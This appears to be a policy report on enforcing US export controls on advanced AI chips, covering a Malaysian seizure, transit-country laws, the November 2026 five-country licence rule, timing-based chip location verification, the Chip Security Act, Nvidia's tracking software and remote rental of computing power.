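On 5 June 2026, customs officers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport opened a consignment described in its papers as computer components and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026), the servers had arrived by air from one Asian country and were due to leave for another. The customs department said a syndicate had chosen Malaysia to avoid restrictions on a direct route. The department announced the seizure three weeks later without naming the chipmaker, the syndicate or the destination.

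The department valued the cargo at 52.92 million ringgit (about $13 million), including duties and taxes. That is around $180,000 per server, well below the roughly $280,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each server in the California case. The servers in this shipment may have held older or fewer chips, or someone may have understated their value. If each held eight chips, the shipment contained 576, less than 0.1% of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's median estimate.

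The seizure shows that Malaysian officers will open and hold transit cargo, which many governments would not do for goods on which they collect no duty. The Next Web cites it as evidence that Malaysia's controls "have teeth", but the false description was enough to justify the seizure, so the case is a poor test of the 2025 permit requirement. A better test would be a case in which customs stopped correctly labelled servers for lack of a permit.

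#### Disclosure by data centres

The disclosure duties that Malaysia announced in November 2026 would extend its oversight from ports to the data centres themselves. Chip import and power use figures would be more useful together because officials could check one against the other. If a site reports importing 1,000 eight-chip B300 servers, which draw up to about 14 kilowatts each, the servers alone could draw up to about 14 megawatts. If the site's electricity bills show an average of 3 megawatts, the servers may be idle, still in their crates or gone. Officials would then have a reason to visit, and they would not need American help to choose the site.

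Power figures cannot show who the customers are or whether the servers are Nvidia's or Huawei's. An operator could also sell its Nvidia machines and fill the racks with others. The scheme's value will depend on how often operators must report and whether anyone audits them.

### Thailand and the United Arab Emirates

Thailand's main law is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019, which lets the government control exports, re-exports and transit. Like Malaysia's catch-all clause, it is limited to items related to weapons of mass destruction. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went from a Thai buyer to China in unmarked boxes. Thai customs could have acted on a false declaration, but would have had more trouble stopping a truthfully declared shipment unless the servers were on Thailand's own control list.

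The UAE's 2021 law on goods subject to non-proliferation controls covers re-export and transit as well as ordinary exports. Dubai needed such a law because the network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had moved centrifuge parts through its free zones two decades earlier. For AI chips, though, the UAE's promises to the US government probably matter more than the law.

### Stopping cargo when the transit country will not

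If the transit country will not open a crate, the United States needs someone else with authority over it. On the high seas, that is normally the country whose flag the ship flies. Other states may board without that country's consent only in a few situations, such as piracy or when a ship has no nationality. In December 2002 the Spanish navy boarded the *So San*, which had no visible flag, and found North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue to Yemen because no law prohibited the sale. It would be even harder to find legal grounds for holding a cargo of servers.

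The Bush administration launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following year. Participating governments pledge to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials, as far as national and international law permit. More than 100 have endorsed it, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE, but not China or Indonesia. Its best-known success was the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya in October 2003. The shipowner agreed to Germany's request to divert to Italy, so nobody had to board the ship by force.

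The initiative is voluntary and creates no new legal powers. The United States also has boarding agreements with countries that have large ship registries, including Panama and Liberia. Some of these agreements treat a lack of reply within two hours as consent, but all of them, like the initiative, cover only weapons of mass destruction and related materials. A government could classify AI chips as "related materials" if it had evidence that a weapons laboratory had ordered them, but it would need a new agreement to cover a shipment to an internet company.

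Targeting ships would also often miss the servers, which are valuable enough to send by air. A cargo plane can fly from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong in about four hours without refuelling. Nobody can board it on the way, so officials have to act before it takes off.

#### Carriers, insurers and banks

Washington can put pressure on the companies that transport and finance the goods. US regulations let BIS order a carrier to return or unload goods when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also forbid anyone to transport, store or finance an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS holds that it can also impose civil penalties on companies that unknowingly help someone break the rules, and a federal appeals court upheld that view in 2022 when it rejected a challenge by FedEx. An airline that flies to the US will therefore probably obey an order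 to return a shipment. But BIS has to know which shipment to ask for, and the order is of little use once the carrier has delivered it. A regional trucking firm with no US business can ignore such an order.

Insurers can refuse to cover illegal cargo, and many policies already exclude shipments that would expose the insurer to sanctions. This deters shipowners, who cannot enter most ports without liability insurance. It does less to deter smugglers who send a few crates on a scheduled flight, because they can lie to the insurer or go without cover.

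Banks have better information, as the payments from China in several of the American cases showed. A dollar payment usually passes through a US bank, which must report suspicious transfers and whose records investigators can subpoena. Buyers can avoid this by paying in yuan through banks with no American business, though a supplier who wants dollars may then ask why.

### The five-country licence

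In November 2026, BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This puts more pressure on governments than any of the methods above, because it applies to a country's whole supply of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on the destination, whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. A hospital in Bangkok and a cloud company with Chinese tenants both need a licensed seller.

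According to National Law Review, BIS will consider each application's effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A company can do nothing about the last two except lobby its own government. BIS also pressed a government through its companies in 2022, when it threatened to list companies in China if the government would not schedule inspections. This time it is using future supplies as leverage, and the companies have not been accused of anything.

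Suppliers to US-headquartered recipients need no licence but must send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so the first were due on 1 December. BIS therefore learns what American cloud companies receive in the five countries only after the chips have arrived.

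The next table shows how the rule treats different destinations, based on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the other law firms' accounts.

| Destination | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved recipients | Presumption of approval |
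| Other countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some weaker chips going to China or Macau |

On paper, a Singaporean telecoms company has a less certain path to a licence than a Saudi one. BIS may well approve most Singaporean applications, but case-by-case review lets it slow them down, without announcing it, if a government stops cooperating.

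The Vanguard USA reports that, under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations. The department can add more countries to the licence requirement after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Import restrictions would be the harshest of these measures and probably the least likely. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, so restricting its exports would hurt American electronics companies as well as Malaysian ones. Entity List designations are easier to impose, but they apply only to particular organisations. Adjusting how quickly licences are processed is a more practical way to put everyday pressure on a government.

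### Trade agreements and bargains with the Gulf states

The United States has also tried to use trade deals to get governments to accept export control duties. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement that committed it to align with US unilateral export controls and to keep its companies from undermining them. In return, the United States held its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products. Taken literally, the commitment would require Malaysia to enforce American controls, which international law does not oblige it to do. Critics in Malaysia said the agreement gave up national sovereignty, and China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns". A joint statement with Thailand that month was vaguer and promised only cooperation on export controls.

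The agreement with Malaysia soon lost much of its value. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers behind those tariffs did not authorise them, which left the agreement's standing in doubt. Malaysia had made its promise to avoid the tariffs, so it is hard to hold the government to it now that the court has struck them down.

The United States offered chips to the Gulf states. In May 2025 it signed a framework with the UAE for cooperation on AI. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

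In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which gets more favourable treatment. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), BIS cited military cooperation and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and the UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Advanced chips can now go without a licence to recipients on an approved list. The list covers Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned companies), named Emirati businesses and named American AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Upgrades The UAE To Favorable Export Control Status* (2026).

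The approval of the two Emirati businesses on the list expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). An expiry date is a good way to enforce a bargain like this because BIS can let the approval lapse without proving a violation or imposing a penalty. The companies therefore have a reason to keep their records in order until then. BIS has less leverage over chips they have already received.

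The UAE's better treatment is weak evidence that it polices chips better than Singapore does. BIS gave military ties as a reason, and the investment promise is unrelated to diversion. A government in Southeast Asia could reasonably conclude that investment and defence cooperation matter as much as customs work.

### Objections and reactions since November 2026

Singapore and Malaysia responded by promising to cooperate, as they had little choice if they wanted more chips. On 17 November Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for keeping Singaporean users supplied. The next day Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should comply with the new restrictions. He told Reuters he was unsure how the rule would affect individual companies' financing.

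Investors reacted faster, and shares in data centre companies listed in Kuala Lumpur fell by double-digit percentages on 17 November, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen*, a German-language article for investors. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be delayed by months. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said. Some Malaysian deals were on hold before the rule, so it did not cause all of the slowdown.

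The exemption for American companies is probably the hardest part of the rule to defend abroad. HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* names Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among those that benefit. Their local competitors must wait for a licence, as must telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. Hendrichs points out that customers who rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected, which gives local customers a reason to switch. The rule may therefore increase dependence on American companies in countries that wanted their own computing power to reduce it.

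The enforcement argument for the exemption is that US courts can reach an American parent's assets and managers. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a small, unknown American firm with a new office in Penang qualifies just as Microsoft does. Hao Global, the shell company in the Texas smuggling case, was also American. A test based on a company's record and size would fit this argument better.

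The choice of countries is also open to question. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion risk. The prosecutions and import figures provide some public evidence for the Southeast Asian countries, but the case for including Brazil is much less clear.

US officials respond that the old rules left a gap. BIS (2026) says it wants to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes while stopping Chinese companies and others from getting around its controls through third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule showed that America was serious about closing loopholes China had exploited for years. Neither statement addresses the complaint about American companies. BIS also said the rule was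 written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the administration was divided over issuing it.

That division matters to a government deciding how much to spend on new inspectors. The rule came out as President Trump was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the rule could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". If Washington might trade the rule away, host countries have some reason to do just enough to keep getting licences. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

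## Tracking where chips are after they are sold

Customs officers can search shipments, and inspectors can visit a data centre if its government lets them in, but between visits nobody outside the building knows whether the chips are still there. Location verification is meant to get that information from the chips themselves. In the version researchers favour, a server sends a message to a chip and times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be. This works even in a country that admits no inspectors, as long as the chip is switched on and connected to the internet.

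### How a delay limits distance

An early account of the method is IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in 2024. For a chip that is supposed to be in Bangkok, it works like this:

1. A server at a known place in Bangkok, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Only a device with that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
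3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the round trip took.
4. The operator of the system converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is new each time, so the owner cannot record answers in advance. The owner also cannot use an ordinary computer in Bangkok to answer for a chip in China, because that computer lacks the key. It would have to forward the number to China and wait for the signature, which takes time.

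Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

If the signed reply reaches the Bangkok server within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

away. Kunming, the nearest large Chinese city, is about 1,270 km from Bangkok, so the chip is not in Kunming. It could still be in China, though, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only about 830 km from Bangkok. Ruling out the whole country takes a reply within about 5.5 milliseconds, which a chip that really is in Bangkok should manage on a good connection. Malaysia has more room. The island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply to a server there within 12 milliseconds is fast enough.

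Real signals are slower than this limit because light in a glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight. An actual reply from Kunming would take 13 milliseconds or more. Some methods use the usual speed of internet traffic to draw a tighter circle around the landmark. IAPS warns that a cheat could defeat them with dark fibre, private cable capacity that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Dark fibre cannot beat the limit set by light in a vacuum, so that limit is safer to use.

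### Why a slow reply proves nothing

If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere within 3,000 km of the server. That area includes Bangkok, Kunming and Shanghai, so the chip may be in China, or near the server on a congested connection. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds another 150 km to the radius.

A dishonest operator can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so one fast reply is enough to show that the chip is near the landmark. The landmark can send a hundred messages and keep only the fastest reply, which protects honest operators from temporary network delays. A regulator could, for example, require one sufficiently fast reply every week and follow up on chips that don't provide one. Landmarks need to be close to the data centres, because even an honest operator's chip in Penang may not be able to reply to a server in Tokyo quickly enough to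 prove anything useful.

IAPS distinguished between locating a chip anywhere in the world and showing only that it is outside certain countries. To locate a chip, the operator compares delays from several landmarks, and an owner can distort the result by adding delay. Showing that a chip is outside certain countries requires only a fast reply from a permitted place. IAPS considered this narrower check worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but left several problems with locating chips worldwide for later research.

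The bound fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a computer in Bangkok could then sign on behalf of a chip in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip, as smugglers have, may be able to do this. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) explains that these fingerprints come from tiny physical differences between chips of the same model. Tee and Happel re-identified up to 100% of chips in small laboratory tests, but the method may confuse some chips when there are millions of them or when a chip has aged.

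### Other ways of locating a chip

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a September study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the alternatives. It judges whether each method is verifiable (an outsider can confirm the result), accurate (the location is precise enough to be useful), secure (the owner cannot fake it) and repeatable (the check is easy to do again). Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timing currently pass all four tests. The rest fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

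| Method | Main weakness | Passes CSET's four tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of replies | Coarse, and needs the chip to be on and connected | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Expensive, and needs access to the building | Yes |
| Video inspection | The owner can stage or fake the footage | No |
| Mail-in inspection | A chip in the post does not show where it was in use | No |
| Inventory software | The owner controls the computers that supply the data | No |
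| Satellite positioning | Weak signal indoors, and cheap to fake | No |
| Location from nearby networks | Depends on public systems that the owner can manipulate | No |

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS estimates that faking them can cost as little as $200. Timing-based methods are accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method, but they are much harder to fake. They suit export controls better because it matters more whether a chip has left a country such as Malaysia than exactly where it is within that country.

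El Español reports that CSET doubts timing can locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 km, even in the best conditions. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are about that far apart, so a company could move chips from a licensed site in one country to an unlicensed site in the other without a clear change in the delays.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that an owner could use AI to fake the feed in a routine video check. In the Super Micro case, dummy servers allegedly fooled people who saw them in person. Timing checks would work better against dummy servers, because an empty chassis with a borrowed serial number has no key and cannot sign anything. They also cover every connected chip, whereas an inspector who samples 20 servers out of 1,000 will probably miss the theft of ten.

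### What tracking would cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for ten landmarks for four years, which might cover the main cities of Southeast Asia but not the whole world. A demonstration on H100 chips used rented Google servers as landmarks, so the operator of a new network may not have to buy its own machines.

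Even $12.5 million for landmarks is modest, about the price of 45 of the servers in the Lui case. But there are also the costs of maintaining the software, keeping a record of where each chip should be, answering owners whose chips have failed a check, and sending people to investigate.

CSET concludes that a tracking system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare timing with physical inspections, and Feldgoise said inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This strongly supports using timing to find suspicious cases, but it is weaker as a forecast because smugglers would change their behaviour once they knew that chips were being tracked. Feldgoise said that the extra costs would deter some smuggling but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

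CSET recommends a central timing system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. Companies could at first choose any method that passes the four tests, and BIS could make one compulsory after a trial period. A single body would keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, because a shell company that has shipped its chips to China will not report itself. CSET also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, since a chipmaker would be checking up on its own customers.

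CSET expects tracking to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but believes the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. A chip that is off, in storage or disconnected cannot respond to a location check. IAPS notes that timing therefore provides little information during shipping and warehousing, when many of the chips in the known smuggling cases disappeared.

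### When the chips are in a refusing state

Suppose 800 chips in Kuala Lumpur respond to a local server every week, until 780 of them stop responding in the same week in March. A broken cable or a lawful move to another building could explain this. The operator can quickly resolve the question by reconnecting the chips or letting someone inspect them. If it does neither, investigators still know who bought the chips, where they were last located and when they stopped responding. They can ask Malaysian customs about cargo that left that week, and ask banks who paid the buyer.

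Tracking is of little further use if the chips have gone to China. Their new owner can block the tracking messages at the edge of its network and keep training models, because the chips need fast links to one another but no outside connection. If a careless owner left them connected, a quick reply to a server in Hong Kong would show that they were nearby, but US officials still couldn't retrieve them.

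The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Lava, a security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. The software showed each chip's exact model and unique identifier, and the chips' internet addresses were in China. Lava cautioned that an address is not conclusive, because an operator can route traffic through China from elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish a violation. Nvidia could presumably use the identifiers to look up the first buyer. But weeks later, no one had publicly explained how the chips had got there, and there was no sign that they had been returned.

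The remaining responses target people outside the refusing state. US officials can still use licence refusals, listings and prosecutions. Nvidia and its distributors can stop selling to the buyer and withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates. However, a working chip will keep running on old software, so the loss of support takes effect slowly.

How quickly an alarm comes therefore makes a large difference. If a smuggler plans twelve equal monthly shipments and the first raises an alarm, a distributor that stops selling after the second keeps the other ten out of China. But the half-billion dollars' worth of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within a few weeks. New servers may spend weeks in transit and installation before anyone expects them to respond to a check, so an alarm could easily have come after the last server had left. A rule that gave buyers a short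 deadline for the first response would help more than frequent checks later.

#### Why not switch the chips off

A chip could in principle be designed to stop working unless its location had been verified recently. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in one region. It also describes a milder version that would slow the links between chips until the owner gave an explanation. Either version would solve the problem of chips that stop reporting their location, because an owner who disconnected a chip would lose some or all of its use.

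The Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress that would require location verification, would not require chips to have mechanisms that hinder their function. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the clause that excludes them, which gives the examples of "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a device to a set area). The Center, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids such mechanisms. But the quoted clause only rules out a requirement, so a chipmaker could still add one voluntarily.

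There are good reasons for the exclusion. If one chip in a thousand wrongly failed a check, a system tracking a million chips would produce a thousand mistaken queries. If it also disabled chips that failed, those thousand would stop working, some of them in hospitals or in the middle of a long training run. Hackers who took control of the off switch could shut down data centres around the world, and foreign buyers would have to trust every future US government not to use it in a dispute.

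Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Foster and the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga led a House version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original text as covering advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. That text would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification but did not endorse the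 bill.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has been diverted, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the date of enactment. The requirement applies to shipments and transfers, so it would not cover a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre and stays there.

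Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted mechanisms as inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and timed signals. These differ greatly in strength. A buyer who would forge shipping papers would also sign a false statement, so if Commerce accepted statements alone, the law would add little to the paperwork smugglers already falsify. Supporters of the bill disagree with some of its readers about who chooses the mechanism. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies decide which method to use and Commerce can demand a second one, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the text as leaving the choice to Commerce.

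Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the audits in the text are only "periodic", so an operator can prepare for them, and that a year is too long. The first complaint is fair, but "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits at random times, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. The year is a maximum, so if the bill becomes law in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 but could act sooner for chips that already have the necessary keys.

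Audits have to remain an option for some sites. Military contractors and banks, for instance, may keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, and a timing system would record these as not responding. The Center for AI Safety cites offline data centres as a reason for the bill's flexible wording.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by early November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. Foster said support among his colleagues had grown with the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. Negotiators have since agreed to include it in the final package alongside the Match Act, with minimal changes according to Eastland's sources. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the package.

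### Objections from industry and from China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia suggests otherwise. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Separately, the H100 demonstration showed that timing works on a chip Nvidia has sold since 2022. Some critics argued that changes to a chip's design take two or three years, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key.

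The association's better point is that the method is untested, since nobody has shown that it works across millions of chips whose owners are trying to beat it. IAPS accepts that technically capable adversaries could manipulate it. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that it would still be a cheap deterrent, particularly to large projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is persuasive for commercial smugglers, but less so for a state that could pay a laboratory to extract keys and then reuse the technique on every chip of the same design.

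Nvidia has also argued that tracking is a security risk and that its chips should have no backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to get in), kill switches or spyware. A timing check needs none of these. The chip signs a number and sends it back, and the landmark receives no information about the data the chip is processing. But any extra software that communicates with the outside can have flaws. Lava found one that let an attacker without a password crash the monitoring in the same Nvidia tool that had exposed the B300s. A central record of where the world's AI chips are would also be valuable to spies and thieves, so whoever kept it would have to protect it well.

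In July 2025, before Congress had passed anything, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. It did not name the experts. Nvidia denied having any such backdoors. The bill's clause on kill switches addresses the shutdown charge in law, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily check what is inside an American chip and has little reason to rely on an American statute.

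The industry fears that such suspicion will spread to other customers and send them to Huawei. This is a weak argument against tracking in China, because US law already bars the sale of Nvidia's best chips there and Beijing restricts purchases of the chips that US law allows. The argument is stronger in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Transformer notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale, so switching now would set these customers back considerably, though that could change.

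Tracking could also increase sales. IAPS argued in 2024 that it would reduce the need for licence requirements covering whole countries. BIS has since imposed such a requirement on five countries, and sellers there want a way to show that their customers are honest. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with an office in Malaysia. He complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November rule risked "vilifying an entire region". But he said that if promising to use tracking software would help his customers get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

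### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia presented an optional tool called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install a small open-source program on their servers, which reads operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine only for the two newer generations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU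 Locations* (2026) adds that it uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be.

By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to accept monitoring as a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced that all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

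This is a real change for a company that had resisted compulsory tracking, but Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will establish a chip's location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Its obvious sanction is to stop supplying a neocloud that removes the software, but it would then lose a customer. The arrangement also has the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid, because Nvidia both sells the chips and collects the evidence about them.

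Fleet Intelligence still monitors only a little over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement might have revealed the gap at Megaspeed because Megaspeed was a cloud company. It would not clearly apply to a distributor, or to a shell company that never claimed to run a cloud.

The software also cannot determine who is using a chip. A server in Johor can answer every message within a few milliseconds and pass every audit while being used only to train a model for a company in Shenzhen.

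## Renting computing power across borders and moving trained models

A company in Shenzhen can use a server in Johor, Malaysia, without owning or importing it. The company signs a contract with a cloud provider and connects over the internet. Its engineers upload their data and code, run the training remotely and download the finished model. Because the server stays in Malaysia, customs officers have no shipment to inspect, and an inspector who visits will find every machine where it should be.

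BIS designed its chip controls around shipments, but a customer who rents computing power receives no chip. The customer sends data and instructions to Malaysia and gets results back. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican who introduced a House bill on the subject, told Congress that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

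Distance is seldom an obstacle to renting computing power abroad. A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 13 hours. Images and video take up more space, but engineers can also carry them on disks.

### Chinese companies in South-East Asian data centres

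In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. The engineers planned to take the finished model home.

In November 2025 the same newspaper described a deal in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was to use them. The Financial Times reported that month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. No court has tested these press accounts, but none of the arrangements they describe requires smuggling chips.

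The total amount of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is much less certain. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If rentals had supplied a quarter of China's total and these chips the rest, rentals would have come to roughly 620,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch thinks smugglers had delivered. The number for the end of 2026 would be higher, because the stock inside China has grown. But the think tank's figures are projections that Singh took from a Nikkei Asia report, so they show only that renting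 may matter about as much as smuggling.

Singh also cites a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if the claim is right, it does not show whether the companies rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones at home.

### What section 744.24 covers

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the US export regulations. It deals with rentals by controlling the hardware they depend on. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre in any foreign country that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual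 licence exceptions do not apply.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as advanced chips, the computers that contain them, related products under other classifications (mostly encryption), and the associated software and technology. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold on its own. A company that builds a covered US chip into a foreign-made machine cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule if it knows of a forbidden use.

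The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to a Chinese customer without exceeding it. But WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting all the access that covered companies receive at a site, so ten Chinese tenants with 76 H100s each would together exceed it. The number of chips allowed falls quickly for newer models, as these figures from National Law Review (2026) show.

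| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
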